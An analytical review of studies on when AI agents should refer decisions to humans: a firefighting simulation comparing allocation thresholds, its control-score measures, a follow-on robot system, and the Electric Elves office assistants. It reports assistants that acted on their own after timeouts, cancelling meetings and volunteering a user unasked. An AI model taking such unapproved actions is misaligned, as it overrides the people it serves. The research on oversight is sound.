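The weights rest on less direct evidence than the number of data points suggests. If all 54 people rated all eight situations, they gave 432 ratings. Verhagen and colleagues do not break down the remaining 721 data points, but they probably came from the follow-up question about changes to the features. Some weights can hardly have come from anywhere else. Both versions of the rescue decision gave the building 30 minutes, so the two printed situations contain no information about how sensitivity changes with time. Slow smoke appeared in neither version of the second decision, and neither version of the first or third mentioned a known victim.

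Answers to these follow-up questions are weaker evidence than ratings. Respondents who had given a low rating had to say when they would have rated the situation above 4, and those who had given a high rating had to say when they would have rated it below 2. They therefore looked for changes big enough to move the rating a long way, which may have inflated the weights of whatever came to mind first. The answers also give a range instead of a number. The paper reports that the four models are statistically significant, but not how much of the variation in the ratings they explain. One respondent could supply many data points that are not independent, so an ordinary regression would make the weights look more certain than they are.

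### The rescue decision, minute by minute

The rescue formula shows best what the threshold does, because R falls steadily as the building burns. With a temperature above the safety threshold and a victim far from the source of the fire, neither of the last two terms applies. At 45 minutes before collapse,

M = 6.47 − 0.050 × 45 = 4.22.

Twenty minutes later M has risen to 5.22. The table adds two variations on the later situation.

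| Minutes left | Temperature | Victim | M | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | High | Distant | 4.22 | Person decides | Agent decides |
| 25 | High | Distant | 5.22 | Person decides | Person decides |
| 25 | High | Close | 4.74 | Person decides | Agent decides |
| 25 | Low | Distant | 3.31 | Agent decides | Agent decides |

M rises by 0.05 per minute of game time. For a distant victim and a high temperature, it passes 3.5 with about 59 minutes left and 5.0 with about 29 minutes left. By the formula alone, the higher threshold therefore gives the decision to the person half an hour of game time later, which is three minutes of real time in the experiment. If the agent finds a critically injured victim during that half hour, the person decides under the 3.5 threshold and the agent decides under the 5.0 threshold, unless the person reallocates the decision.

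The task probably shortened the gap between the two agents. The temperature exceeds the safety threshold only when 50 minutes are left, and until then the display shows it as close to the threshold. The rescue formula has no separate term for "close". If the agents treat it as "below", M is about 2.1 just before that moment and jumps to about 4.0 when the temperature exceeds the threshold. The agent with the lower threshold for M would then start referring rescue decisions with 50 minutes left instead of 59, some 20 minutes before the other agent. If the agent has extinguished more than 80 per cent of the fires with 25 minutes left, the temperature returns to "close". On the same assumption, M then falls from 5.22 to 3.31, and both agents would keep a decision they would otherwise have referred.

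A straight line is also a crude model of how people's judgement changes over two and a half hours. With 120 minutes left and a low temperature, the formula gives −1.44 on a scale that starts at 0. This does not affect the allocation, because the score is far below either threshold. But the survey described the rescue decision only at 30 minutes, so the further R is from 30, the more the prediction depends on the assumption that the relationship is linear.

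### Where the thresholds came from

Verhagen and colleagues based their thresholds on how comfortable respondents said they would feel if the robot made each decision, from −3 (extremely uncomfortable) to +3 (extremely comfortable). Comfort fell as sensitivity rose, and a regression line crossed from positive to negative at a sensitivity of 4.2. The researchers considered 4.2 the appropriate threshold but used 3.5 and 5.0 instead, to compare a less autonomous agent with a more autonomous one. They chose these two values because they are roughly the same distance from 4.2 and easy to work with.

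Neither agent in the experiment therefore used the threshold that the survey supported. The agent with a threshold of 3.5 refers some decisions to people that respondents would, on average, have been happy to leave to it, while the agent with a threshold of 5.0 keeps some that made them uncomfortable. These thresholds are reasonable for an experiment, but nobody proposed either for use at a real fire. *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time influence human ...* (Ibanez, 2024), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, used the same simulation with a single threshold of 4.1, closer to the survey's 4.2.

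People's comfort with an agent's decision does not show whether the agent or a person would decide better. The survey asked only about the robot, and a respondent who was uncomfortable with it choosing between a victim's life and a firefighter's may have been just as uncomfortable with a person doing so. Respondents also had to imagine how the robot would decide. In the simulation, both agents follow the firefighting guidelines as far as possible, while the participants who took over from them came from the university and the researchers' personal contacts and had done one tutorial. The agent would quite possibly have made the better decision in some situations where people were least willing to let it decide. Replacing these participants with an experienced fire officer would change that comparison but not the threshold, because the formula does not account for who receives the referral.

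Discomfort may still be a good reason to refer a decision. People can reasonably want a human being to decide who gets rescued, even if that makes the decision less accurate, because a human being can answer for the choice afterwards. If so, comfort is a more relevant basis for the threshold than accuracy, but it matters whose comfort the researchers measured. The figure of 4.2 is an average over 54 people, and trapped victims, firefighters or the public in Rotterdam might choose a different threshold. A designer could instead set the threshold by estimating the harm caused by missed decisions and by needless referrals.

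### Three ways to explain a referral

Participants received one of three explanations when an agent allocated a decision. The first contained only the situation, the options, M and the allocation, which every participant saw.

The second added a picture of how much each feature had contributed to M. The researchers calculated the contributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members according to what each adds. Each feature's contribution is how far it moves the score from an average prediction, which the researchers call the baseline moral sensitivity, so the baseline and the contributions add up to M. For a linear formula whose features vary independently, a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. If the average rescue situation had 40 minutes left (an invented figure), having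 25 minutes left would contribute −0.05 × (25 − 40) = +0.75.

This shows why the score is high, but a supervisor who sees a number of minutes and its contribution on a chart can't tell whether that number is high or low for a fire. Wu (2024) raises this problem in *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, another Delft bachelor's thesis. Wu's version of the robot searched for a combination of changed features that would have led to the opposite allocation, and added it to the chart. Participants who saw it rated the robot as more capable, though they were no more satisfied with the explanations. Pietroianu (2024) tried a simpler remedy in *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots*, putting the contributions into sentences instead of a bar chart. Trust was somewhat higher among participants who read the sentences, but they were also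 more inclined to trust technology to begin with.

The third explanation in the 2025 experiment showed the possible good and bad consequences of each option, in a layout as similar as possible to the picture of contributions. Verhagen and colleagues call this the more ethical explanation and the picture of contributions the more technical one. They wrote the consequences by hand before the experiment, from what they knew about the tasks. The agent did not predict the consequences or use them to calculate M, so a participant could see serious consequences listed next to a modest score. That might be useful, since the list gives the person a reason, independent of the formula, to question the allocation. Participants did take back more decisions when they saw consequences. But the approach depends on someone knowing in advance what can go wrong. The researchers could know this because they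 had built the building and decided when the iron would fall. A fire brigade would have to write such texts for situations it has not yet met, or have the robot predict consequences and accept that it will sometimes get them wrong.

### Ratings and harm

M predicts how morally sensitive people would consider a situation to be, not how much harm will follow if the agent decides badly. The two often go together, as when time runs out in a burning building, but they seem to diverge when a victim is close to the source of the fire, which lowers the score in the rescue formula by 0.48. Since M rises by 0.05 a minute, the agent starts referring the decision about that victim to a person almost ten minutes later than it would for a victim further away. With 25 minutes left and a high temperature, the agent with a threshold of 5.0 refers the decision about the distant victim and decides about the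 close one itself.

Respondents may have thought that a victim next to the fire was beyond help, or that the place was obviously too dangerous for firefighters, which would have made the decision seem clearer and so less of a dilemma. The survey's wording may also explain the ratings. If its two versions follow the order in which the appendix prints the values, one combined a close victim with a high temperature and the other a distant victim with a low temperature. Those ratings alone can't separate the effect of distance from that of temperature, and only the follow-up answers could have done so. Whichever explanation is right, someone defending the robot's conduct after a fire would struggle to explain why a person needed to consider other victims but not the one nearest the flames.

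The score also leaves out the plumes of smoke that some large fires give off, although these matter a great deal to whether a rescue is safe in the simulation. When the temperature is above the safety threshold, firefighters can still go in safely if the agent has put out at least one of the fires with a plume. None of the four formulas includes the plumes, so at 45 minutes, with a high temperature and a distant victim, M is 4.22 whether sending in a crew is safe or not. The score fails the tracking condition here because it doesn't reflect whether the rescuers would be safe. The participant can make up for this by watching the fires, but neither M nor the picture of contributions would prompt anyone to do so. In the simulation such a mistake does little harm, because firefighters turn back whenever conditions are too dangerous.

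The model predicts sensitivity, but descriptions of it can easily confuse sensitivity with danger. Ibanez writes that the robot predicts how dangerous a situation is and decides or defers accordingly. A supervisor who read the score that way would mistake a low M for a sign that little could go wrong.

Verhagen and colleagues argue that the model suits their purpose, which was to study how people respond to different thresholds and explanations. For that they needed scores that were reasonable, easy to interpret and able to produce both kinds of agent. They concede that the agents simplify real firefighting and that the formulas apply only to this domain, but argue that others could use the same method elsewhere. They also say that they avoided an arbitrary choice of features by keeping only statistically significant predictors. This defence works for the experiment, because researchers can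 learn how participants react to a score and an allocation even if the score is imperfect. It is less convincing for the method, because a feature can be a significant predictor of ratings and still change the score in a way that nobody would endorse on reflection.

The researchers defend the threshold by arguing that no absolute ground truth exists for when a sensitive decision should go to a person. They admit that 4.2 is subjective, but think it is better to base the number on human judgements than to pick one arbitrarily, and that people will trust agents only if the agents match what people are comfortable with. They also expect that a different reference value would barely have changed their results, since they used 4.2 only to judge whether participants intervened correctly. These arguments are fair, but the lack of a ground truth applies more to the threshold than to the formulas.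 The researchers could have tested whether the formulas predict ratings by asking a second group of people, ideally including firefighters, to rate situations that the first survey had not described.

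## What a higher threshold did to oversight in the firefighting experiment

The two firefighting agents differ only in their allocation thresholds, so comparing them shows how the threshold affects the human supervisor. Verhagen and colleagues had 72 people each do two search-and-rescue tasks, one with the agent that refers decisions scoring above 3.5 and one with the agent that refers only those above 5.0. They varied which agent and which task came first, so that practice would not favour either threshold. Each participant saw one kind of explanation in both tasks: the score alone, the picture of feature contributions, or the possible consequences of each option.

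The researchers set both thresholds. Participants could see the predicted sensitivity and reallocate any decision, but they could not change the threshold. The sample was young and well educated. At least 68 participants were under 35, and 46 had a master's degree or a doctorate. Each session lasted about an hour, and the researchers interviewed 22 participants about why they did or did not intervene.

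### How people responded to the two agents

| | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the agent referred | 70.62% | 18.58% |
| Trust in the agent's capacity (0 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Moral trust in the agent (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Combined score for meaningful human control | 50.58% | 46.90% |

The published test results imply that participants faced about 1,900 allocations, or 13 per task. The agent referred about nine of the 13 to the participant with the lower threshold, and two or three with the higher one. Yet when the researchers asked afterwards, only 38 of the 72 participants (52.78 per cent) said they had noticed a difference between the agents.

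This has some innocent explanations. Thirteen decisions are not many to learn a pattern from, and the two tasks differed in other ways, since participants knew the number of victims in only one of them. The result should still worry anyone who wants supervisors to understand the system they answer for. These participants worked with both agents within an hour. A supervisor whose agent got a higher threshold in a software update might see the old and new behaviour weeks apart, and would notice only that fewer decisions reached them.

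The 38 people who had noticed a difference also said which agent they would choose in real life. Twenty-two preferred the less autonomous one, 11 preferred the more autonomous one, and five had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues cite this to support their conclusion that people prefer more involvement to more agent autonomy. But the other 34 participants noticed no difference, so those 22 people are 31 per cent of the whole sample. If the 33 people with a preference had each chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time. The survey answers on trust and agreement are better evidence because they come from every participant.

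Participants rated how well 16 words described each agent. Eight of the words concern capacity, such as "capable" and "reliable", and eight concern morality, such as "sincere" and "ethical". On a scale of 0 to 7, moral trust was 0.37 points higher in the agent with the lower threshold, a statistically significant difference. Trust in capacity was 0.27 points higher in the same agent, which was not significant. The two gaps are similar in size, so participants may well have judged the agent that kept more decisions slightly worse in both respects, with only the moral gap large enough for the test to detect.

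Participants also agreed more with the allocations of the agent with the lower threshold, both in what they reported and in how they acted. The researchers measured agreement in action as the share of allocations that a participant did not override. They argue that this share is closely tied to meaningful human control, since a person who overrides an agent is evidently not complying passively. The share is hard to interpret in this experiment because participants overrode the more autonomous, higher-threshold agent more often, which suggests more active supervision, but they also had many more reasons to override it.

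The share of victims rescued did not differ significantly between the agents with the lower and higher thresholds. Every team rescued at least 82 per cent of the victims, and most teams rescued them all. The researchers had designed the tasks so that nearly everyone could succeed, and firefighters in the simulation turn back when conditions are too dangerous, so a bad decision seldom led to a death. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the extra human decisions under the lower threshold would save or endanger anyone at a real fire.

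### The decisions people left with the agent

With the higher threshold, but not the lower one, the agent kept some decisions that scored 4.2 or more. Participants should have taken these back, by a standard that the researchers took from their survey on comfort. On average, participants took back 27 per cent of them and missed the other 73 per cent.

The figure varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points around a mean of 27, probably partly because each person had few chances to take back a decision. In a chart of reallocations, the researchers divide the scores into ranges containing 25 decisions on average for each type of explanation. If the ranges from 4.2 upwards were about as full as the rest, there were around 300 such decisions, or roughly four per participant. A typical participant would then have taken back one decision out of four. Someone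 who took back none would have scored 0 per cent and someone who took back two would have scored 50 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that participants struggled to act on the responsibility they had assumed, and recommend involving people more. But some of the missed decisions may have been deliberate. In interviews, people who had not intervened mostly said that they trusted the agents and found them competent, predictable and ethical. They had some reason to, because the agents followed firefighting guidelines and nearly all the victims were getting out.

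That matters for accountability, because a supervisor who considers a decision and leaves it to the agent can give a reason afterwards. It matters less if the purpose of the threshold is to make sure a person decides. In that case, one would expect trust in the agent to weaken the safeguard, because people stop taking decisions back once the agent has done well for a while. The tasks lasted at most 15 minutes, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the 27 per cent would change over months of good performance.

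### What explaining the consequences changed

Participants who saw the possible consequences of each option took decisions back more often than those who saw feature contributions or only the score, but the effect was small. Participants could leave an allocation as it was, take the decision themselves or give it to the agent. The association between the type of explanation and this choice had a Cramér's V of 0.086, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

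The p-value of that test, below 0.0001, overstates the certainty of the effect because the test treats about 1,900 allocations as independent. Each participant supplied about 26 of them, and a person inclined to intervene will do so repeatedly. A separate test that compared people rather than individual allocations also found that explanations made a difference (p < 0.05). The effect is therefore probably real, but the evidence is moderate.

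Oversight also seems to have occurred where it was most needed. With the higher threshold, people who saw consequences took back a growing share of decisions as the score rose beyond 4.1, while the share stayed flat in the other two groups. The researchers read this trend off their chart and did not test it separately. Each point on the chart represents about 25 decisions, so a single decision moves it by about four percentage points, and the trend needs confirming in a larger experiment.

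Verhagen and colleagues suggest that the list of consequences reminded people of their responsibility. One participant explained a reallocation by saying that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". Among the interviewees who had taken decisions back, five who saw consequences gave reasons to do with control and responsibility, as did four who saw feature contributions and none who saw only the score. In this small sample, either explanation brought responsibility to mind, and the consequences did so hardly more often than the feature contributions. Something else about the consequences may have prompted the extra interventions, such as the plain statement that a victim could die.

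The explanations made no significant difference to the combined control score (p = 0.17), even though people who saw consequences intervened more. The researchers' breakdown of the score suggests that two changes offset each other. When people saw consequences, poor handling of the allocations limited their scores less often, but a poor sense of control over the task did so more often. Taking back more decisions leaves less time to keep an overview, so people may have gained control over the allocations but lost some over the task as a whole.

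### How the control score works

The score combines five measures, each of which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Where it comes from | How often it was the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control over the task | Seven survey statements, for instance on overview and time pressure | 19.05% |
| Involvement | Questions about the situation while the task was paused | 19.05% |
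| Understanding of the agent | Questions about the agent while the task was paused | 39.46% |
| Interaction with the agent | The share of allocations that the participant handled correctly | 10.20% |
| Understanding of moral responsibility | Two survey questions | 12.24% |

The calculation starts with the first two measures and takes the lower one. It compares this with the lower of the next two, keeps the smaller value, and finally compares that with the fifth measure. The nested steps come to the same thing as taking the minimum of all five:

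control score = min(sense of control, involvement, understanding, interaction, responsibility)

Suppose a participant scores 0.60, 0.75, 0.50, 0.85 and 0.67 (invented figures). The control score is the lowest of these, 0.50, and it would still be 0.50 if the participant had handled every allocation perfectly. The lowest score is used because a supervisor who understands the agent completely but has no time to act is not in control, and an average could still give that supervisor a high score.

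This scoring method, the cascade approach, comes from research on automated driving by Simeon Calvert and colleagues. In its original form, people rate four aspects of tracing on a six-point scale, for example in the case of an inattentive driver who has trouble taking the wheel back from an automated car. Verhagen and colleagues presented the method to their focus group of five experts in 2024. Two were computer scientists, and the others came from engineering, law and human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. The researchers gave them six deliberately provocative statements to debate for an hour and a half.

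Most of the experts considered the cascade approach a valuable tool, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. But all of them wanted to see the separate scores as well as the final one, because combining the scores loses information. They also rejected a pass mark, because they thought meaningful human control comes in degrees and a designer should aim for the highest score attainable. Some disagreed that assessing the concept requires quantifying it.

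An example from the 2024 paper shows why the separate scores matter. An overloaded operator might get a final score of 0, and an inexperienced one a 2. The overloaded operator looks worse but may lack only the ability to interact with the robot, which the designers could restore by having the robot send fewer messages. The inexperienced operator may be weak in three respects and need much more help. Verhagen and colleagues recommended using all the scores. In 2025 they published the average of the combined score and how often each measure was the lowest, but not the average of each measure under each threshold.

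The measure that most often set the score, understanding of the agent, also has weaknesses. It depended partly on memory, because the questions included which victim the agent had found in a particular office. Other questions covered when the agent would keep a decision or refer it, and the correct answer for both agents was that it compared the predicted sensitivity with its threshold. No question covered where the threshold lay, so a participant could get full marks without realising that one agent referred nearly four times as many decisions as the other.

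A score of about 50 per cent is the lowest of five quite different measures, and 0.5 on a survey about time pressure may not be comparable to 0.5 on a memory question, so the score does not mean that people had half the control they should have had. Comparing the two thresholds is more useful, because the same people answered the same kinds of questions with both agents. The scores differ by 3.68 percentage points, about a third of a standard deviation. One more correct answer out of the eight questions about the agent in each task would raise a participant's understanding score by 12.5 points.

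### How much of the advantage is built in

Part of the lower threshold's advantage may come from the way the researchers measured interaction. When the threshold is 3.5, a participant who never reallocates anything gets a perfect score for interaction, because the agent keeps only decisions scoring 3.5 or less and participants are only expected to take back those scoring 4.2 or more. When the threshold is 5.0, the agent also keeps decisions scoring from 4.2 to 5.0, and the same participant gets a lower score for not taking them back.

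Interaction affected the control score only when it was the lowest of the five measures, which happened in 1.37 per cent of cases with the lower threshold and 18.92 per cent with the higher one. These percentages fit counts of 1 in 73 and 14 in 74. The totals are slightly more than 72, presumably because two measures sometimes tied for lowest.

So at most 14 people can have contributed to the built-in effect. If the researchers left interaction out, each of those 14 scores would rise to that person's next-lowest measure. The total advantage of the lower threshold is 3.68 × 72, or about 265 points, so the 14 scores would have to rise by an average of about 19 points to cancel it. The table shows some smaller rises, ignoring the one participant whose score was limited by interaction under the lower threshold.

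| Average rise for the 14 participants | Rise in the mean score with the higher threshold | Share of the advantage explained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.0 | 26% |
| 10 points | 1.9 | 53% |
| 19 points | 3.7 | 100% |

The next-lowest measures are unpublished, so the true figure is unknown. The measure probably doesn't account for the whole advantage, because that would require an average rise of 19 points, which is large when the control scores have a standard deviation of only 10 to 12. A rise of ten points is quite plausible, and would mean that about half of the advantage was built into the measure. The full difference was significant at p < 0.05, but with 72 participants half of it probably would not have been.

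The measure is supposed to represent a person's ability to interact with the agent, but it can improve without the supervisor becoming more able. An agent that keeps no decisions above 4.2 leaves its supervisor none to miss. One can fairly argue that this is the purpose of a low threshold, and that it puts the team as a whole under better human control. The result is also partly circular, because the researchers used 4.2 to define which decisions belong to people. An agent that refers all of those decisions will look better by that definition whatever its supervisor does.

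The higher threshold would have scored much worse under another measure. In 2024, Verhagen and colleagues planned to measure interaction by the hit rate, the share of the agent's wrongly kept decisions that the person takes back. The measure they used in 2025 also gives credit for correctly leaving a decision alone. Had they used the hit rate, nobody with wrongly kept decisions to catch could have had a control score above their own hit rate, and the average with the higher threshold could hardly have exceeded 27 per cent. However, the lower threshold would have had no hit rate, because the agent wrongly kept nothing. The broader measure made it possible to compare the thresholds, but it obscured how seldom people caught wrongly kept decisions.

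The lower threshold also had a drawback, which did show in the control score. A participant's own sense of control was the lowest measure in 26.03 per cent of cases with the lower threshold and 12.16 per cent with the higher one. Part of that gap arises because interaction was the lowest measure in 14 cases with the higher threshold, leaving fewer in which sense of control could be lowest. Without those cases, the shares are 26 and 15 per cent. People who had to make nine decisions instead of two or three were apparently more likely to lose the overview or feel short of time. The researchers expect training to help, and suspect that people would not like an agent that referred nearly every decision to them either.

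The experiment compared only two thresholds, 3.5 and 5.0, so it can't show which threshold is best. Neither agent used 4.2, for example, and no group made all the decisions itself. The control score might fall steadily as the threshold rises, or it might stay level up to some point and then drop. The recommendation to involve people more is reasonable for a designer choosing between the two tested thresholds, but it does not follow that 2.5 would be better than 3.5.

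### Who people held responsible

For the fifth measure, participants answered one question about how morally responsible they held themselves for bad outcomes, such as losing victims or putting firefighters at risk, and another about how responsible they held the agent. Verhagen and colleagues took the scale from a 2022 study by Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues, who compared working with an AI and with a human expert on ethical decisions.

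The researchers averaged each participant's ratings of their own responsibility and the agent's. For the average to represent people's understanding of their own responsibility, the agent's rating has to be reversed first, so that a high rating lowers the score. The researchers do not mention doing this. If they didn't, participants who held both themselves and the agent fully responsible got the highest possible score, while those who took all the responsibility themselves got only half that score. This would be the opposite of what the researchers wanted, since they hold that explanations should never lead people to shift accountability to the agent.

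They also conclude that people take on greater moral responsibility when an agent explains consequences. Their evidence is that people took back more decisions and that some mentioned responsibility in interviews. They do not report how answers to the two responsibility questions differed between types of explanation, so it is unclear whether people who intervened more also felt more responsible for what happened.

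Verhagen and colleagues cite a 2014 study of autonomous vehicles by Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley as evidence that people blame agents less when the agents have more autonomy. In the firefighting task, however, people had less moral trust in the more autonomous agent. The researchers suggest that the results differed because participants could intervene, which gave them something to disagree about. But low trust does not imply blame, since a person can think that an agent should not decide whether firefighters risk their lives and still not blame it when a rescue fails.

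### Explanations tested by students

The bachelor's students at Delft who used the same simulation in 2024 varied the explanation, not the threshold. Their experiments therefore don't directly test how much an agent should decide on its own, but they show how hard it is to make the rule clear to a supervisor. In *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, Pandeva (2024) took the most direct approach and told 20 participants how the agent allocates decisions in general. Another 20 saw explanations of the particular case, often with a picture of the feature contributions. Trust in the agent and satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the groups.

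The content of the general statements given to participants may be part of the reason. According to one, when a victim is close to the fire source and the temperature is high, the predicted sensitivity is below the threshold in 76.92 per cent of cases. Pandeva calculated such figures by putting many combinations of values into the formulas. This one fits the rescue formula with a threshold of 4.1 if she tried every tenth minute from 10 to 130. But in the 2025 version of the task, the temperature exceeds the safety threshold only during the last 50 minutes, and the score for a close victim is below 4.1 for about 12 of those minutes, roughly a quarter. If her version had the same timing, the statement gave participants the wrong idea of who would usually decide.

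Pietroianu found that moral trust was 0.68 points higher among people who read sentences than among those who saw a bar chart, nearly twice the gap between the two thresholds in the 2025 experiment. The result is less striking because the groups also differed in their general trust in technology and in education. Of the 20 people who read sentences, 13 had a bachelor's degree, compared with one of the 20 who saw charts. Both student experiments had only 20 people per group, too few to detect a modest effect reliably, so Pandeva's failure to find a difference is weak evidence that general explanations are useless.

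### The robot system that followed

Verhagen later built a system for a physical robot, TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching), which he describes in his 2026 dissertation. TEAMS predicts how attractive each reachable spot on the map is as the robot's next destination, and does not allocate decisions by moral sensitivity. Its 22 rules, based on conversations with firefighters, turn travel time, clutter on the way, and distance to doors, victims and obstacles into a value from 0 to 1.

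The system has no allocation threshold. The robot always proposes the three most attractive destinations, the person picks one, and the robot drives there by itself. The person can see the camera image, the map and a chart of what made each destination attractive, and marks victims, doors and obstacles. The person can't send the robot anywhere else, and two people who tried the system said this limited their control. Firefighters had told the researchers they preferred active and explicit control to a fully autonomous robot, so the design involves a person in every choice of destination, including trivial ones.

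Four people used TEAMS to control a small research robot, searching rooms made of moving boxes for waste bins with sad faces that stood in for victims. They preferred it to steering with a joystick and crashed less. But in 15-minute searches, they found a median of 33 per cent of the victims with TEAMS and 75 per cent with the joystick. Another 26 people only watched videos of both systems. On average, they preferred the joystick and judged TEAMS to be more work for the operator. With only four people using the robot, this is weak evidence that asking a person to approve each step can slow a search down.

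An expert who had operated firefighting robots also watched the videos. He valued the autonomous driving because steering by camera through smoke is hard, but he wanted to be able to take over completely when none of the three destinations was right. Verhagen has not yet tested TEAMS on a fire brigade's robot or at its training sites. He proposes a comparison in which people allocate the moral decisions themselves, before anyone tries allocation by the agent in realistic conditions.

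## Office assistants that decide when to ask

In the hospital and fire simulations, the person sat at the screen throughout the task and could always receive a referral, but office workers go to lunch, drive home and ignore messages. Around 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California had this problem with Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that handled daily chores for their research group. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* how the assistants decided when to ask their users and what went wrong when nobody answered.

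Each user had an assistant called Friday, which could order lunch, volunteer its user for a research presentation and track where the user was. The hardest thing it regularly had to decide was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. If Friday wrongly told the other attendees that the user was not coming, they might start without someone they needed, and if it told them nothing, they waited. Few of these decisions were morally sensitive, and Friday did not predict sensitivity. Its designers instead had to work out whether asking would help and how long an answer would take, neither of which a sensitivity score measures.

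### The first version and its mistakes

The first version of Friday learned from its user's answers. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen features of the situation and asked what the user wanted and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching series of questions about a situation. One tree predicted what the user would choose, and the other predicted whether the user would want to make the decision. The user's answers, rather than a numerical threshold, determined which decisions Friday referred to the user.

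When the second tree indicated a referral, Friday asked the user and waited indefinitely. Colleagues turned up for meetings and wasted their time because no answer came. The researchers then added a limit, so that Friday decided by itself after five minutes of silence. Once this version was running around the clock, different users' assistants made some dramatic mistakes:

- One cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
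- One cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- One volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give, after generalising too far and running out of time.

Scerri and colleagues blame the rigid handover of control. Friday either kept a decision or handed it over, and took it back when the time limit expired, however risky it was for Friday to decide. This explains the cancelled research meeting and the unwanted presentation well, but the other two mistakes less well. The 50 postponements came from a rule that didn't account for how much each one annoyed the other participants, and Friday cancelled the director's meeting without weighing the harm a mistake would do. The researchers recognised these faults too, so their replacement weighed the harm from mistakes and planned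 several steps ahead.

### Planning the whole sequence

The new version could plan, for example, to ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting to gain time, wait again and then decide. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) distinguishes agents that act at once, after a fixed delay, after a delay computed from some measure, or only when another party has responded. Electric Elves had first tried waiting for a response and later a fixed delay, whereas the new version of Friday computed the delay.

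The quantity it predicted was the expected value of each sequence to the whole team. For the sequence "ask, then decide alone at time T if no reply has come", this is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [A(T) − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the chance that the user has not replied by time T. H and A are the expected quality of the human's decision and the agent's decision, taking into account how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be. W(t) is the harm to the team from having no decision until time t. The first term covers replies that come in time, and the second covers cases where no reply comes in time.

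Postponing the meeting makes further waiting cheaper, but has a price of its own. If Friday postpones at time s by d minutes, at a price K, then the cost of waiting until a later time t changes from W(t) to

W(s) + [W(t − d) − W(s − d)] + K

The team has already lost value by waiting until s. After that, it loses value at the lower rate that applied d minutes earlier, and disrupting everyone's schedule adds a further loss.

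### One meeting, two users

Suppose the user's decision is worth 40 and Friday's is worth 10. Waiting t minutes reduces either value by 2^(t/3) − 1, a loss that grows quickly. These figures are invented, but the reply times come from Scerri and colleagues, whose users took an average of five minutes to answer at their workstations and an hour on a handheld computer. The chance of a reply in the next minute stays constant, as in the researchers' calculations.

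If Friday asks a user at a workstation and makes the decision itself when no reply comes within five minutes, the chance of a reply in time is 1 − e^(−5/5), or 63.2 per cent. The decision is then worth 0.632 × 40 + 0.368 × 10 = 29.0 on average. Waiting reduces this by 1.3 on average, to 27.7.

| Friday decides after | User at a workstation | User with a handheld computer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes, without asking | 10.0 | 10.0 |
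| 5 minutes | 27.7 | 10.3 |
| 15 minutes | 34.1 | −9.1 |
| 30 minutes | 28.5 | −646 |

A 15-minute limit is close to the best possible for the user at a workstation, but for the user with the handheld it is worse than not asking. The meeting and the harm from a mistake are the same in both columns, so no single time limit would have suited both users.

Postponing the meeting can help with the user who is hard to reach. Without postponing, Friday's best plan is to wait about three minutes before deciding, which is worth 10.5. If Friday postpones the meeting by 15 minutes as soon as it asks, the penalty for further waiting falls to 1/32 of its earlier level, and Friday can wait about 18 minutes before deciding. This plan is worth 16.2 before subtracting the penalty for postponing, so it is better if that penalty is below 5.7.

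The researchers' own estimates show a similar pattern. For a small meeting with the user in the office, they valued asking and then deciding at 41.9, and deciding without asking at 14.8. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, they valued both at 14.6, so asking gained nothing. They valued asking and then waiting indefinitely at −277 in the best case and about −200 quadrillion in the worst. The worst-case figure is unrealistically large because they assumed that the harm from waiting grows exponentially.

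The assumption that the harm from waiting accelerates also supports the idea that Friday should eventually take a decision back. According to Scerri and colleagues, if the harm grows steadily instead and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to hand over a decision should leave it with the user indefinitely. Each extra minute of waiting adds the same harm and offers the same chance of a reply, so the agent never gets a new reason to stop. In practice, a long silence may be such a reason, because it suggests that the user has not seen the message.

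### Seven months in the office

Friday planned with a Markov decision process, which finds the best action for every state a situation might reach. Each meeting had about 2,800 states, which combined factors such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied. The researchers chose how much weight to give each penalty. They set no separate allocation threshold, since Friday asked whenever asking had the highest expected value.

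The users could answer Friday's questions or request a delay in a dialogue box. They could not edit the weights but could add constraints, which took priority over expected value. For example, some users prohibited Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and a user could also stop it from acting alone in the five minutes before a meeting.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that the assistants never repeated the earlier disasters and that their remaining errors were mostly asking a few minutes too early. Some users adapted to Friday by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case it decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others disliked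 having their location posted on a web page. *Electric Elves*, a later review of the project by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), lists privacy, social norms and the division of control among the project's main lessons.

This is only modest evidence for planned sequences. The developers were among the users, and they did not run the old and new versions side by side. The new version also prohibited a fourth postponement of the same meeting, and that rule alone would have prevented the series of 50. Not every decision needed elaborate planning. Friday also had to decide when to stop taking bids from people willing to give a presentation. Conditions there hardly varied, and in a test on past cases, three lines of code for "ask, then decide" stopped the bidding at nearly the same time as the full planner.

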